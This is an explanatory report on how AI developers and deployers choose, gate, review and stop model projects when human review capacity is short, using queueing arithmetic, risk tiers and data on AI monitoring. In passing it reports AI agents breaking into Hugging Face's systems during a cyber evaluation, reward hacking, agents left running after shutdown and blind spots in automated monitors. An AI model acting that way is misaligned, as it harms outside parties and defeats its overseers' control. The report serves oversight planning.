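# Choosing, reviewing and stopping AI model projects when oversight capacity is limited

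## What is decided, and why review capacity runs short

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) run many projects at once: training runs for new models, adaptations of existing ones, products, and software agents that use the models to carry out tasks. Hospitals, banks and government agencies that buy AI also run many systems at once. Each organisation has to decide which work should go ahead, how closely to check it and when to stop it. Few people can do the checking, and at AI developers the amount of work to check has grown very quickly since 2024.

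A *model project* is any unit of AI work that someone can approve or stop separately, such as a training run, a fine-tune (further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose), a deployment, or a product that depends on a model.

### One model from idea to release

A developer that wants a new *frontier model*, meaning one at or near the most capable of its time, starts with ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An idea dropped at the outset has taken only a few hours of thought, and a busy laboratory has to drop many. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how it uses its own Claude models, Anthropic describes having far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than its staff can pursue.

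Small experiments come next. Researchers write code, gather data, and train small models with and without a proposed change, then compare them on measures such as pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss measures how well a model can compress the information in text after its first stage of training, and that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. A team can therefore abandon a weak design before spending much on it.

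Then the developer commits to *pretraining* at full size, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. The run ties up expensive hardware until it ends, so starting it is the first decision that is expensive to reverse. Engineers watch for signs of failure and can stop the run midway. Kaplan reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different reason to stop. Laboratories would hold themselves to shared limits, defined partly by pretraining loss, and go past a limit only after reaching a set milestone in how well they can understand and monitor what AI systems do. The timing of the next run would then depend on the state of oversight rather than the budget.

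The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks in simulated environments and receives a reward for success. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL. A developer that assessed the model only at the end of pretraining would miss any abilities and faults RL added, so an RL run needs its own decision.

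After RL, staff start to use the model inside the company, sometimes long before customers can. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give a good reason to treat internal use as a decision in its own right. Recent high-profile incidents involved models that their developers had not deployed publicly, so a rule that takes effect only at public deployment would not have covered them. The paper names large-scale training, internal use, external deployment and the response to incidents as the major points of approval.

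After release, a developer can still withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

The further a project is along this path, the more is lost by stopping it or by missing a problem. Bodkin and colleagues note that when a flaw in research code or data reaches a trained model, the developer has to retrain the model to remove it, and may never detect it.

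### How one project becomes thirty

A pretrained model seldom leads to a single product. The developer might put it through two RL runs with different mixes of tasks, make three fine-tunes of the better result, and build four products on those. With the pretraining run itself, that makes ten projects. If the previous generation is still in service and the next one is already in early experiments, the total heads towards thirty, and nobody need ever have sat down and planned thirty projects. (The numbers are invented, but the branching is ordinary.)

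A hospital that trains no models gets into a similar position by buying AI systems. It may have one that transcribes consultations, another that sorts scans by urgency, a billing assistant and an appointments chatbot. Each is a model project, since the hospital can approve it or switch it off without touching the others. The hospital had no say over pretraining or RL and usually cannot inspect either. When a supplier replaces the underlying model, the hospital has to review a system it already approved. The same few clinicians and technical staff have to make all of these judgements.

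Banks start with an advantage, because American supervisors have long expected them to document their models and to log and fix problems. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision of that guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that both are novel and changing quickly. Public agencies in Europe can draw on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. However, Bodkin and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify well how much understanding is enough.

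### Choosing, gating, halting and terminating

Three kinds of decision run through all this work, and people often blur them.

*Choosing* means comparing projects and deciding which ones get staff, computing power and reviewers. *Gating* means deciding whether a single project may continue past a set point, called a *gate*. At each gate, a named person or body reviews stated evidence and decides on a go, a no-go, or a conditional go, which lets the project proceed with limits and a date for meeting the full standard.

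Stopping takes two forms. A *halt* interrupts work already under way, which may restart later, while a *termination* ends a project for good. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI halted some training in 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of the startup Hugging Face. Unlike a no-go, which keeps a project from entering its next stage, a halt can interrupt a project that has passed every gate so far, in response to something that has happened since.

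Separate committees can make these decisions independently only while reviewers have time to spare. If reviewers have 300 hours a month and ten projects each need 30, the time available just meets the need. When managers admit an eleventh project, a large RL run that needs 120 hours, the need rises to 420. If reviewers divide their time in proportion to need, every project gets 71% of the review it should have, and the ten older ones fall from 30 hours to about 21 each, although nothing about them has changed. If managers give the new run its full 120 hours, the others get 18 each. The remaining option is to make some projects wait for review.

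Whoever admits a project is also deciding how well everyone else's work gets checked, usually without knowing it. Decisions made at review gates, in turn, affect how much review time is available. A no-go frees the time the project would have used later, so a gate that lets every project through frees none. Terminating a project that has used 20 of its 30 review hours frees only the last 10, whereas terminating it early would have freed nearly all of them. A halt may at first take up extra hours, since someone has to find out what went wrong and judge whether a restart is safe. An organisation with no spare review time is least able to absorb this, which is a reason to hold some back when choosing projects.

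### Why expected return is a poor guide

Organizations usually choose projects by expected return. They weight each possible gain and loss by its probability, add up the results, and fund the projects with the highest totals. This is sensible for many business decisions, but it works less well for AI projects in two respects.

The developer receives the gain from a project while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a project would earn its developer $50 million but carries a 1% chance of an accident causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the project has an expected loss of $50 million when everyone is counted. If the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected gain is $40 million. It would therefore rank this project above one worth $30 million with no such risk.

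The definition of risk that a company adopts can hide this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, which covers organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. A company whose main objective is revenue could apply ISO 31000 conscientiously and still give very little weight to harm to strangers. Ziosi and colleagues draw mainly on Guide 51 because they consider frontier AI a setting where protecting life comes first.

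Ranking projects by private return can understate their value as easily as overstate it, because benefits spill over to other people just as harms do. A useful medical model, for example, may be worth far more to patients than the developer ever earns from it. Another difficulty with ranking by return is that some harm cannot be undone. A postponed benefit usually arrives later, though too late for patients who needed it in the meantime. Nobody can take back a dangerous capability after outsiders have copied it.

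The risk of irreversible harm also accumulates across projects, which a ranking of individual projects does not show. A 1% chance of disaster may look tolerable for one project with a good return. With fifty such projects and independent risks, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or just under 40%. After a disaster, there may be no later projects to average the loss over.

Safety therefore has to be a criterion in its own right, and no sales forecast will supply the answer. Somebody has to look.

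### Oversight capacity, demand and the gap

Chan and colleagues say an actor has *oversight* of AI research to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. A manager who approves code that no one has understood exercises some control, but not informed control.

*Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, which takes in expertise as well as labour and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved:

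gap = demand − oversight achieved

The subtraction leaves out capacity because an organisation can have capacity and not use it. Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as reasons. In the earlier example, reviews need 420 hours and reviewers have 300. If a release date is close and managers let the reviewers use only 240, the gap is 180 hours. Hiring could close 120 of those, but the other 60 will remain until managers stop skipping reviews.

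Hours are a crude measure of review capacity, since a reviewer who has lost track of the code can spend all 30 of them and achieve little. There is also no agreed level of need. Chan and colleagues ask what would raise or lower demand for oversight rather than how much is needed, because people differ over how much speed and money they would trade for it.

Their main interest is what happens as AI takes over more of the research. This shift could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review. AI systems leave extensive logs, written reasoning and intermediate outputs, so an auditor can have more evidence than with a human colleague's work. Developers can build automated review tools, and they can monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. Demand for review might fall if better AI systems make fewer errors than people do.

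It could also widen the gap, and there are more ways for that to happen. AI researchers work faster than human ones and produce more code, experiments and decisions for someone to check. They may also make more errors, because of limited ability, training data that an attacker has poisoned, or reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose). If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next model may be a bigger jump. Review capacity can also shrink as results become harder to follow, companies employ fewer human researchers, and those who remain lose the hands-on knowledge needed to spot mistakes. In the extreme case, a handful of people would make decisions about dangerous capabilities with little oversight.

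Whether automation eases the shortage of review capacity depends heavily on how people use the time it saves. Chan and colleagues concede that researchers could spend it on making models more capable, which would raise demand for oversight again. It also depends on whether automated reviewers are good enough to count as capacity. Anthropic describes the problem using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to set the overall pace. If a change takes nine hours to write and one to review, and AI cuts the writing to an hour, the writing is nine times faster but the whole job is only five times faster, and review goes from a tenth of the total time to half.

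Three measurements from 2026 suggest that AI developers are short of review capacity; the case for hospitals, banks and agencies rests more on analogy. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls human code review "a new bottleneck". It warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines, whether or not they are useful.

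Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same strain in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with detectable AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. This suggests that reviewers were paying less attention but doesn't prove it, because cleaner code would also attract fewer comments. However, the share of changes without detectable AI use that got some human review held roughly steady, as we would expect if reviewers kept up the procedure but had less time to read the code.

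Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic released in September 2026, including that about 30,000 AI agents are at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person, or one for every 2,000 flagged. That may be enough if the software picks the right 50, but the human reviewers cannot tell from those cases whether it does, because they see only what it passes on.

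## Counting the projects and measuring review capacity

Whether an organisation has enough reviewers depends on how many projects it is running and how many hours its staff can actually spend on review. Both numbers are harder to measure than they seem.

### The register

Someone has to keep a *register*, a single list of every model project now running. Each entry gives the project's owner, the model, what that model can reach, the stage of the work and the next gate. Here are three invented entries:

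| Project | Owner | Model | Access | Stage | Next gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL run on coding tasks | RL team lead | New base model | Runs code, no internet | Training | Internal use, 14 March |
| Fine-tune for billing queries | Product manager | Previous generation | Customer invoices | Testing | Release, 2 April |
| Security test by an outside firm | Evaluations lead | New base model, safeguards lowered | Simulated network | Running | End of test, 9 March |

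The security test is easy to forget because the work happens elsewhere. After incidents in cyber evaluations that involved outside partners, OpenAI committed to reviewing how it agrees the scope of such tests, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what conditions should stop a test. The register should include these details before a test starts.

It isn't obvious what should count as one project. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Nobody will keep a register with a line for every agent run. Bodkin and colleagues, who faced the same problem in deciding what an auditor should examine, define a unit of work by its purpose and effect, so one unit may include hundreds of concurrent agent runs. They hold whoever directed the work and accepted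 its results accountable for all of it. The same rule would suit a register of projects.

People are most tempted to leave out projects that no customer will ever see. A list of products would have missed the pre-release model in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. Projects left off the list also go unmonitored. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run that used tools. After the incident, staff reviewed the paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume, which is much faster with a current list.

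Small fine-tunes go unlisted for a different reason. They cost too little to be included in a register that sets a minimum budget. But a fine-tune can inherit faults from its parent model and change behaviour that reviewers have already approved. If reviewers later find a fault in a pretrained model, they need to trace it to the products built on it, which they can't do if the register omits the fine-tunes in between.

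When an entry is closed, the work also has to stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, describe how an organisation can shut down a supervising agent while the agents it launched keep running unseen. They recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down every agent below it, and that each agent should have a time limit in case that fails.

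### Reviewer hours, by expertise

In the earlier example reviewers had 300 hours a month and an ordinary project needed 30, which suggests ten reviews a month. That is right only if any reviewer can do any part of any review. Suppose the hours divide like this:

| Expertise | Hours a month | Hours per review | Reviews a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 120 | 8 | 15 |
| Model evaluation | 100 | 12 | 8 |
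| Biology | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Law and privacy | 60 | 6 | 10 |

The team can finish at most five reviews a month because the biologists' hours run out first. Another security engineer would not raise that limit, but ten more biologist hours a month would raise it to seven and a half.

The hours per review should come from records, since plans tend to be optimistic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident, but its staff went back twice, for two days each time, to clear up how OpenAI had built the datasets and to work from a fuller set of transcripts (METR, 2026). Chan and colleagues suggest software that would classify what researchers do on screen, including reviewing AI output. It would measure hours but not mental effort, and they expect some staff to object on privacy grounds.

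### Why queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

If a team can finish five reviews a month, delays become serious well before new projects reach five a month.

*Little's law*, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the quantities involved:

projects in review = arrival rate × time in review

If four projects arrive a month and each spends two months in review, on average eight are in review at any time. This relationship, Little's law, holds for long-run averages in any stable process, regardless of the order in which projects are reviewed. It can help check official claims about review times. If the register shows an average of twelve projects in review and four arrive each month, the average review takes three months, whatever the official target is.

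To predict the time in review we need a model of the queue. In the simplest one, a single team takes one project at a time in order of arrival. Say the team can finish μ reviews a month, λ projects arrive, and L is the average number already waiting or under review. A new project has L projects ahead of it, each taking 1/μ of a month on average, and then needs 1/μ for its own review. Its time in review, W, is therefore (L + 1)/μ. By Little's law, L = λW. Substituting that and solving for W gives

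W = 1 / (μ − λ)

or one divided by the difference between the completion rate and the arrival rate. For a team that can finish five a month:

| Arrivals a month | Capacity in use | Mean time in review | Projects waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1 month | 4 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 2 months | 9 |
| 4.75 | 95% | 4 months | 19 |

The review itself takes about six days in every row, and the rest is waiting. Arrivals rise by less than a fifth from the top row to the bottom, but the total time in review quadruples because projects arrive unevenly and some reviews run long. A team can't carry over unused time from quiet weeks, and when it is nearly full it has little spare time to clear a backlog.

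The formula assumes that projects arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a project and that the team works at a constant average pace.

Real reviews are probably more regular than this. If every review took exactly the same time, the wait before a review starts would halve, from 3.8 months to 1.9 in the bottom row. Real arrivals are probably less regular, though, because teams hurry to submit work before release dates, and that lengthens the queue. The figures are also long-run averages, which a queue this close to full load takes years to reach. I wouldn't plan for exactly 19 projects, but the delay climbs steeply near full load in all these cases. At five or more arrivals a month, the queue never stops growing, so it has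 no long-run average.

### Fewer projects or faster reviewers

Managers with a four-month queue can urge reviewers to work faster or run fewer projects. If reviewers cut a sixth off each review, they can finish six a month. Based on the formula alone, with 4.75 arrivals a month, the time in review then falls from four months to 0.8.

The formula counts a review as finished whether or not the reviewer found the problems. Suppose the hurried reviews miss enough problems that one in six has to be done again. The team then has 5.7 reviews a month to do, and the queue is back to 19 projects and four months each. This assumes that somebody notices what the reviewers missed.

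A limit on concurrent projects reduces arrivals instead. Suppose each running project sends the reviewers something new every four months on average, such as a new version or a request for wider access, whether or not they have cleared its last submission. Nineteen projects then produce 4.75 submissions a month, and sixteen produce 4. Capping the number at sixteen cuts the time in review from four months to one without reviewers having to read faster. By the same arithmetic, a manager whose register lists sixteen projects but omits three small fine-tunes will expect reviews to take one month when they actually take four.

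Under the limit, three projects have to wait or never start, and if their owners are queueing for a place, some of the delay has only moved to before the project starts. But a project that hasn't started uses no computing power and can't cause an accident, so this is much better than letting it run unreviewed while it waits. An organisation can also cap the review queue directly. If it allows no more than five projects in review at once, the average time in review for accepted projects is about 17 days, according to the same model with 4.75 arrivals. The team turns away about 15% of submissions, which their owners must postpone or drop.

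### What happens to review under load

The case for a limit depends on hurried reviews being worse, and the best data on this come from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The measure of output was merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

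Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their preferred estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46.

Reviewers' workload depends on the total number of pull requests. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed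 at about half.

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, and roughly doubled their number of approvals without comment. So visible engagement per person hardly changed, even with a mandate, generous budgets and twice the load. I take this as decent evidence that it is hard to increase the capacity for careful review by asking for more.

The study is weaker evidence that anything went wrong as a result. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Reviewers also left about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on the same author's other work, so they don't appear to have been careless. He and colleagues caution that their quality measures would miss slow-growing defects and incidents. They studied one company, where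 developers chose when to adopt AI. Code review is also only a stand-in for reviewing a training run, where a flaw may be much harder to spot and reverse.

Other studies address review quality more directly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review quality can fall when approval requests are too frequent or reviewers are short of time.

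Reid and colleagues describe how this happens. Reviewers come to over-trust automated output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure gets through.

### Measures of oversight, and limits that bind

An organisation therefore needs to measure how well its reviewers are doing as well as how many hours they have. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, most of which bear on oversight. They consider three of these the most practical for a company to start with:

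- a survey, perhaps attached to the sign-off for decisions such as launching a training run, that asks how far AI shaped the decision and what oversight people exercised over it
- the time-tracking software mentioned above
- a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including those that need none

The most informative metric, and the most laborious to collect, is the defect rate in a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, analyses and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, staff would record who reviewed it and how, what defects they found, how serious these were and how late they were found. If the defect rate rises, the oversight gap is probably widening. Agreeing on what counts as a defect is fairly easy for code but much harder for a scientific conclusion, and the measured rate leaves out defects that nobody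 finds.

To cover some of that blind spot, Chan and colleagues also suggest controlled experiments in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage research and the company measures the percentage of attempts its oversight catches. These experiments test whether the safeguards can work, but they don't measure how often a model would attempt sabotage unprompted or how attentive reviewers are on a normal day.

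Bodkin and colleagues object that metrics like these don't establish what value should make anyone stop. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, but neither company has proposed thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits.

Reid and colleagues come closer to a binding rule. They recommend a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for a given period, set separately for each *risk tier* (a group of projects that get the same depth of review because they could cause similar harm). The organisation would track the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, review time per item, and how often reviewers escalate or overrule. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation must slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, rather than tell reviewers to speed up.

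They give no figure for the maximum, but one of their other recommendations suggests how to find it. An organisation can slip known errors into the stream of approvals and count how many its reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors when they handle ten items a day, 17 at fifteen items and 11 at twenty-five. The limit then belongs somewhere near fifteen. (The numbers are invented, and a real test would need more than 20 errors to separate 18 from 17.)

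It is also worth measuring how much review each model needs, because models with similar accuracy can need very different amounts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### What AI monitors add, and what they cost

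AI developers now use models to monitor other models because software can read far more than people can. In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. When a classifier flags something worrying, the case goes to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Serious cases then go to staff.

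Even when checks that use little compute run first, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the *inference* compute (the computing used to run models) of the work it covers, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of hardware would have only about 83 of every 100 units of inference compute left for the work itself.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how much the monitors flag. Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, its monitors flag 1% of them, and each flag takes a person 15 minutes to review. That makes 100 flags and 25 hours of review a day. If each reviewer can concentrate on this material for five hours a day, five reviewers must work every day, including weekends. That is 750 hours over a 30-day month, two and a half times what the whole review team had in the earlier example, and none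 of that time is spent on gate reviews.

Actual alert rates can be far lower. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months from tens of millions of sessions. That is six or seven a day, or less than two hours' reading a day at 15 minutes each. At the same pace, Anthropic's 50 cases a week would take about 12 hours. Reading all of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's software flags each week would take 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 600 reviewers.

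Fifteen minutes may also be too little for the cases that matter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

Most of the added capacity therefore comes from the automated filtering, and its value depends on what the filter misses. Cutting the flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the 25 hours of daily review to two and a half, but nobody would read the 90 sessions that were no longer flagged, some of which may contain real problems. Reid and colleagues warn that a model judge may make the same errors as the system it is judging, in which case a second model adds less than it seems to.

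Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions gives only a rough upper limit on how many problems were missed. Reading twenty a day would take five hours. If a month of this turned up no problems, the organisation could be fairly confident that fewer than about one unflagged session in 200 was a problem, but that could still mean nearly 50 missed problems a day. Testing with planted cases is a better use of those hours, because the tester knows how many there were to find.

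## Deciding how much review each project needs

An organisation with more projects than its reviewers can cover has to choose which projects get less attention. The usual method is triage, which means sorting projects into risk tiers before review.

### Forty projects in three tiers

Suppose an organisation has 40 projects and a full review takes 80 hours. It sorts them like this:

| Tier | Projects | Hours each | Total hours |
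|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 80 | 480 |
| Middle | 14 | 20 | 280 |
| Low | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All | 40 | | 800 |

The review team in the earlier example had 300 hours a month, or 900 a quarter, so it could finish the tiered reviews within a quarter. Full reviews of all 40 projects would take 3,200 hours, or more than ten months, and by then many of the projects would have changed.

The time saved by giving low-tier projects a lighter review is only worth having if projects are sorted correctly. Suppose, using invented rates, that one high-tier project in ten has a serious fault, that a full review finds 90% of such faults, and that a two-hour check finds 10%. If all six high-tier projects are in the right tier, reviewers will miss 0.06 serious faults on average. If one of the six is put in the low tier by mistake, they will miss 0.14, more than twice as many, although the mistake will appear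 to save 78 hours of review.

Excessive caution also wastes review time. Moving all 20 low-tier projects to the middle tier to be safe would add 360 hours, or 45%, and unless the team grows, those hours come out of the high-tier reviews. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) that unrealistic expectations about eliminating risk can lead organisations to waste scarce resources and can make triage impractical.

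Spot checks help find projects in the wrong tier. Each quarter, reviewers could draw four low-tier projects at random and give them the 20-hour review. That adds 18 hours per project, or 72 in all, and raises the total by 9% to 872 hours. If one of the 20 projects is in the wrong tier, a draw has a one in five chance of including it. If three are, the chance of including at least one is about half. If reviewers draw from all 20 projects every quarter, a single misplaced project has a 59% chance of being drawn within a year. Drawing without repeats would guarantee that it was drawn within five quarters, but a team drawn in the first quarter would know that it would not be checked again for a year.

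A quicker check is for someone outside each project to answer the sorting questions again. At an hour per low-tier project, this takes 20 hours. It would catch answers that were too generous, but not information a project team had left out. The two checks bring the total to 892 hours, which leaves the review team eight hours a quarter for anything unexpected. By the earlier queue arithmetic, a team that full will soon have a backlog.

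### What raises a project's tier

Six features matter most:

| Feature | Points to a lower tier | Points to a higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reach | A wrong answer annoys one user | Deaths or injuries, or losses for many people |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct the error within hours | Leaked data, published weights, a harmed patient |
| Autonomy | A person approves each action | The system acts for hours without approval |
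| Access | Fixed inputs and no tools | Runs code, holds passwords, reaches the internet |
| Novelty | Reviewers have seen this model in this use | New training method or new setting |
| Base model | Older model whose limits testers know | New frontier model |

Older advice gives too little weight to access and to the base model. In 2023, NIST suggested that AI systems might start with a lower priority if they interact only with other computer systems and were trained on non-sensitive data. But an agent in a cyber evaluation interacts only with other computer systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such an evaluation. NIST did add that lower-priority systems can still affect people downstream and need regular reassessment.

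Adding up scores for each feature is a poor way to set review tiers, because low scores on some features can offset a high score for severity. Hajkowicz (2025), in *Evaluating and prioritising artificial intelligence projects*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends a scorecard of this kind for comparing projects, with a weight for each criterion. For example, a hospital tool that recommends drug doses might use an old, familiar model and have a nurse approve every dose. On a scale of one to five, it might score five for severity, five for how hard the harm is to reverse and one for everything else, which averages 2.3 if the weights are equal. An office assistant that scores three on every feature would rank as riskier, although it is very unlikely to kill anyone.

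Setting the tier by the highest single score has the opposite fault, because it would put every project built on a new frontier model in the high tier, including one that tidies meeting notes.

The level of review should depend on how severe and permanent the worst plausible harm is, and on whether the system has the ability and access to cause it. A project with a severe worst case should stay in the high tier unless reviewers can name the ability or access the system lacks. Human approval alone shouldn't move a project to a lower tier, because people can easily start approving without checking. The White House budget office (OMB) similarly tells agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. These judgments are less certain for new projects, which is a reason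 to start them one tier higher.

"Access" should also include what the model could reach if one barrier failed. OpenAI now designs its research systems so that one compromised workload is not enough to open a path to the internet. Without that kind of design, a single software flaw may give internet access to a project whose register entry says "no internet".

By these standards, two of the three projects in the sample register belong in the high tier. The RL run has no internet access, but it trains a new base model that runs code. The security test will be over in days and uses a simulated network, but the outside firm has lowered the model's safeguards. The middle tier seems right for the billing fine-tune. It uses an older model, and the company can refund a wrong charge but can't take back leaked invoices.

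How much review an agent needs also depends on whom it deals with. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that meet only their own organisation's agents, agents that meet partners' agents under shared rules, and agents that meet strangers on the open internet. The organisation has less control in each successive case, so a customer-service agent should get more review when it starts to deal with customers' own agents as well as customers.

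### Moving a project up midway

A tier reflects what reviewers knew when they assigned it. Several events should make them reconsider:

- a developer or supplier replaces the underlying model
- the team gives the system new tools, passwords or internet access, or lowers its safeguards for a test
- a trial grows into a regular service, or people start to use the system for something else
- testers find an ability that reviewers had assumed the model lacked
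- another project with the same model or data has an incident

OMB considers a modification to an AI system significant if it changes the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Agencies must schedule a reassessment after such a modification.

When reviewers first assign a project to a tier, they can write down the conditions that would move it to another one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends something close to this for models that a bank considers immaterial. The bank may do little more than list these models, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. A low-tier entry might therefore read "moves up if it gains write access or serves more than 500 customers a day". The entry takes a minute to write, and because the conditions are already set, the project's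 owner can't later argue about whether a change was important.

One finding can raise the level of review that many projects need at once. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI already required monitoring for RL training and evaluations that involved tools, and it extended that requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security to Astra work and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new standard. Eleven days later, a significant number of workloads were still paused, and the company was moving safety and alignment research to new environments first.

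In the 40-project example, suppose five middle-tier projects share a base model and testers find a dangerous ability in it. Each project now needs another 60 hours of review, or 300 hours in all, which is the team's entire capacity for a month. The team also has its normal work to do, so most of the five projects will have to stop and wait. Managers can use the register to calculate these extra hours for each base model in advance.

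### Rules and guidance for organisations that deploy AI

NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising the 2023 version. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the map function should give an organisation enough context for an initial go/no-go decision about designing, developing or deploying a system. By then staff have documented the purpose, the users, the likely benefits and harms, and any components from other suppliers. The time-consuming testing comes later, in the measure function, so rejecting a project at this point takes very little reviewer time. However, NIST does not set a level of acceptable risk, so two hospitals could follow its advice carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product.

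US federal agencies have firmer rules, which effectively create two tiers. OMB calls a use of AI high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes this of certain uses, including patient diagnosis, parole decisions, traffic control and eligibility for benefits. For a high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review that assessment, and get a signature from the person accepting the risk. After deployment, it must monitor the system and give people a way to appeal. If it can't meet these requirements, it must safely stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver and reports it to OMB within 30 days.

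Most AI uses at federal agencies fall outside the high-impact tier. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent database, lists 445 as high-impact, or about 12%. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify uses of common commercial software on a single form but requires them to report each high-impact use individually.

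Classifying AI uses as high-impact turned out to be quicker than reviewing them, and the label doesn't add reviewers. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring those uses up to the minimum standard, but FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that several parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required assessments and described the work as in progress.

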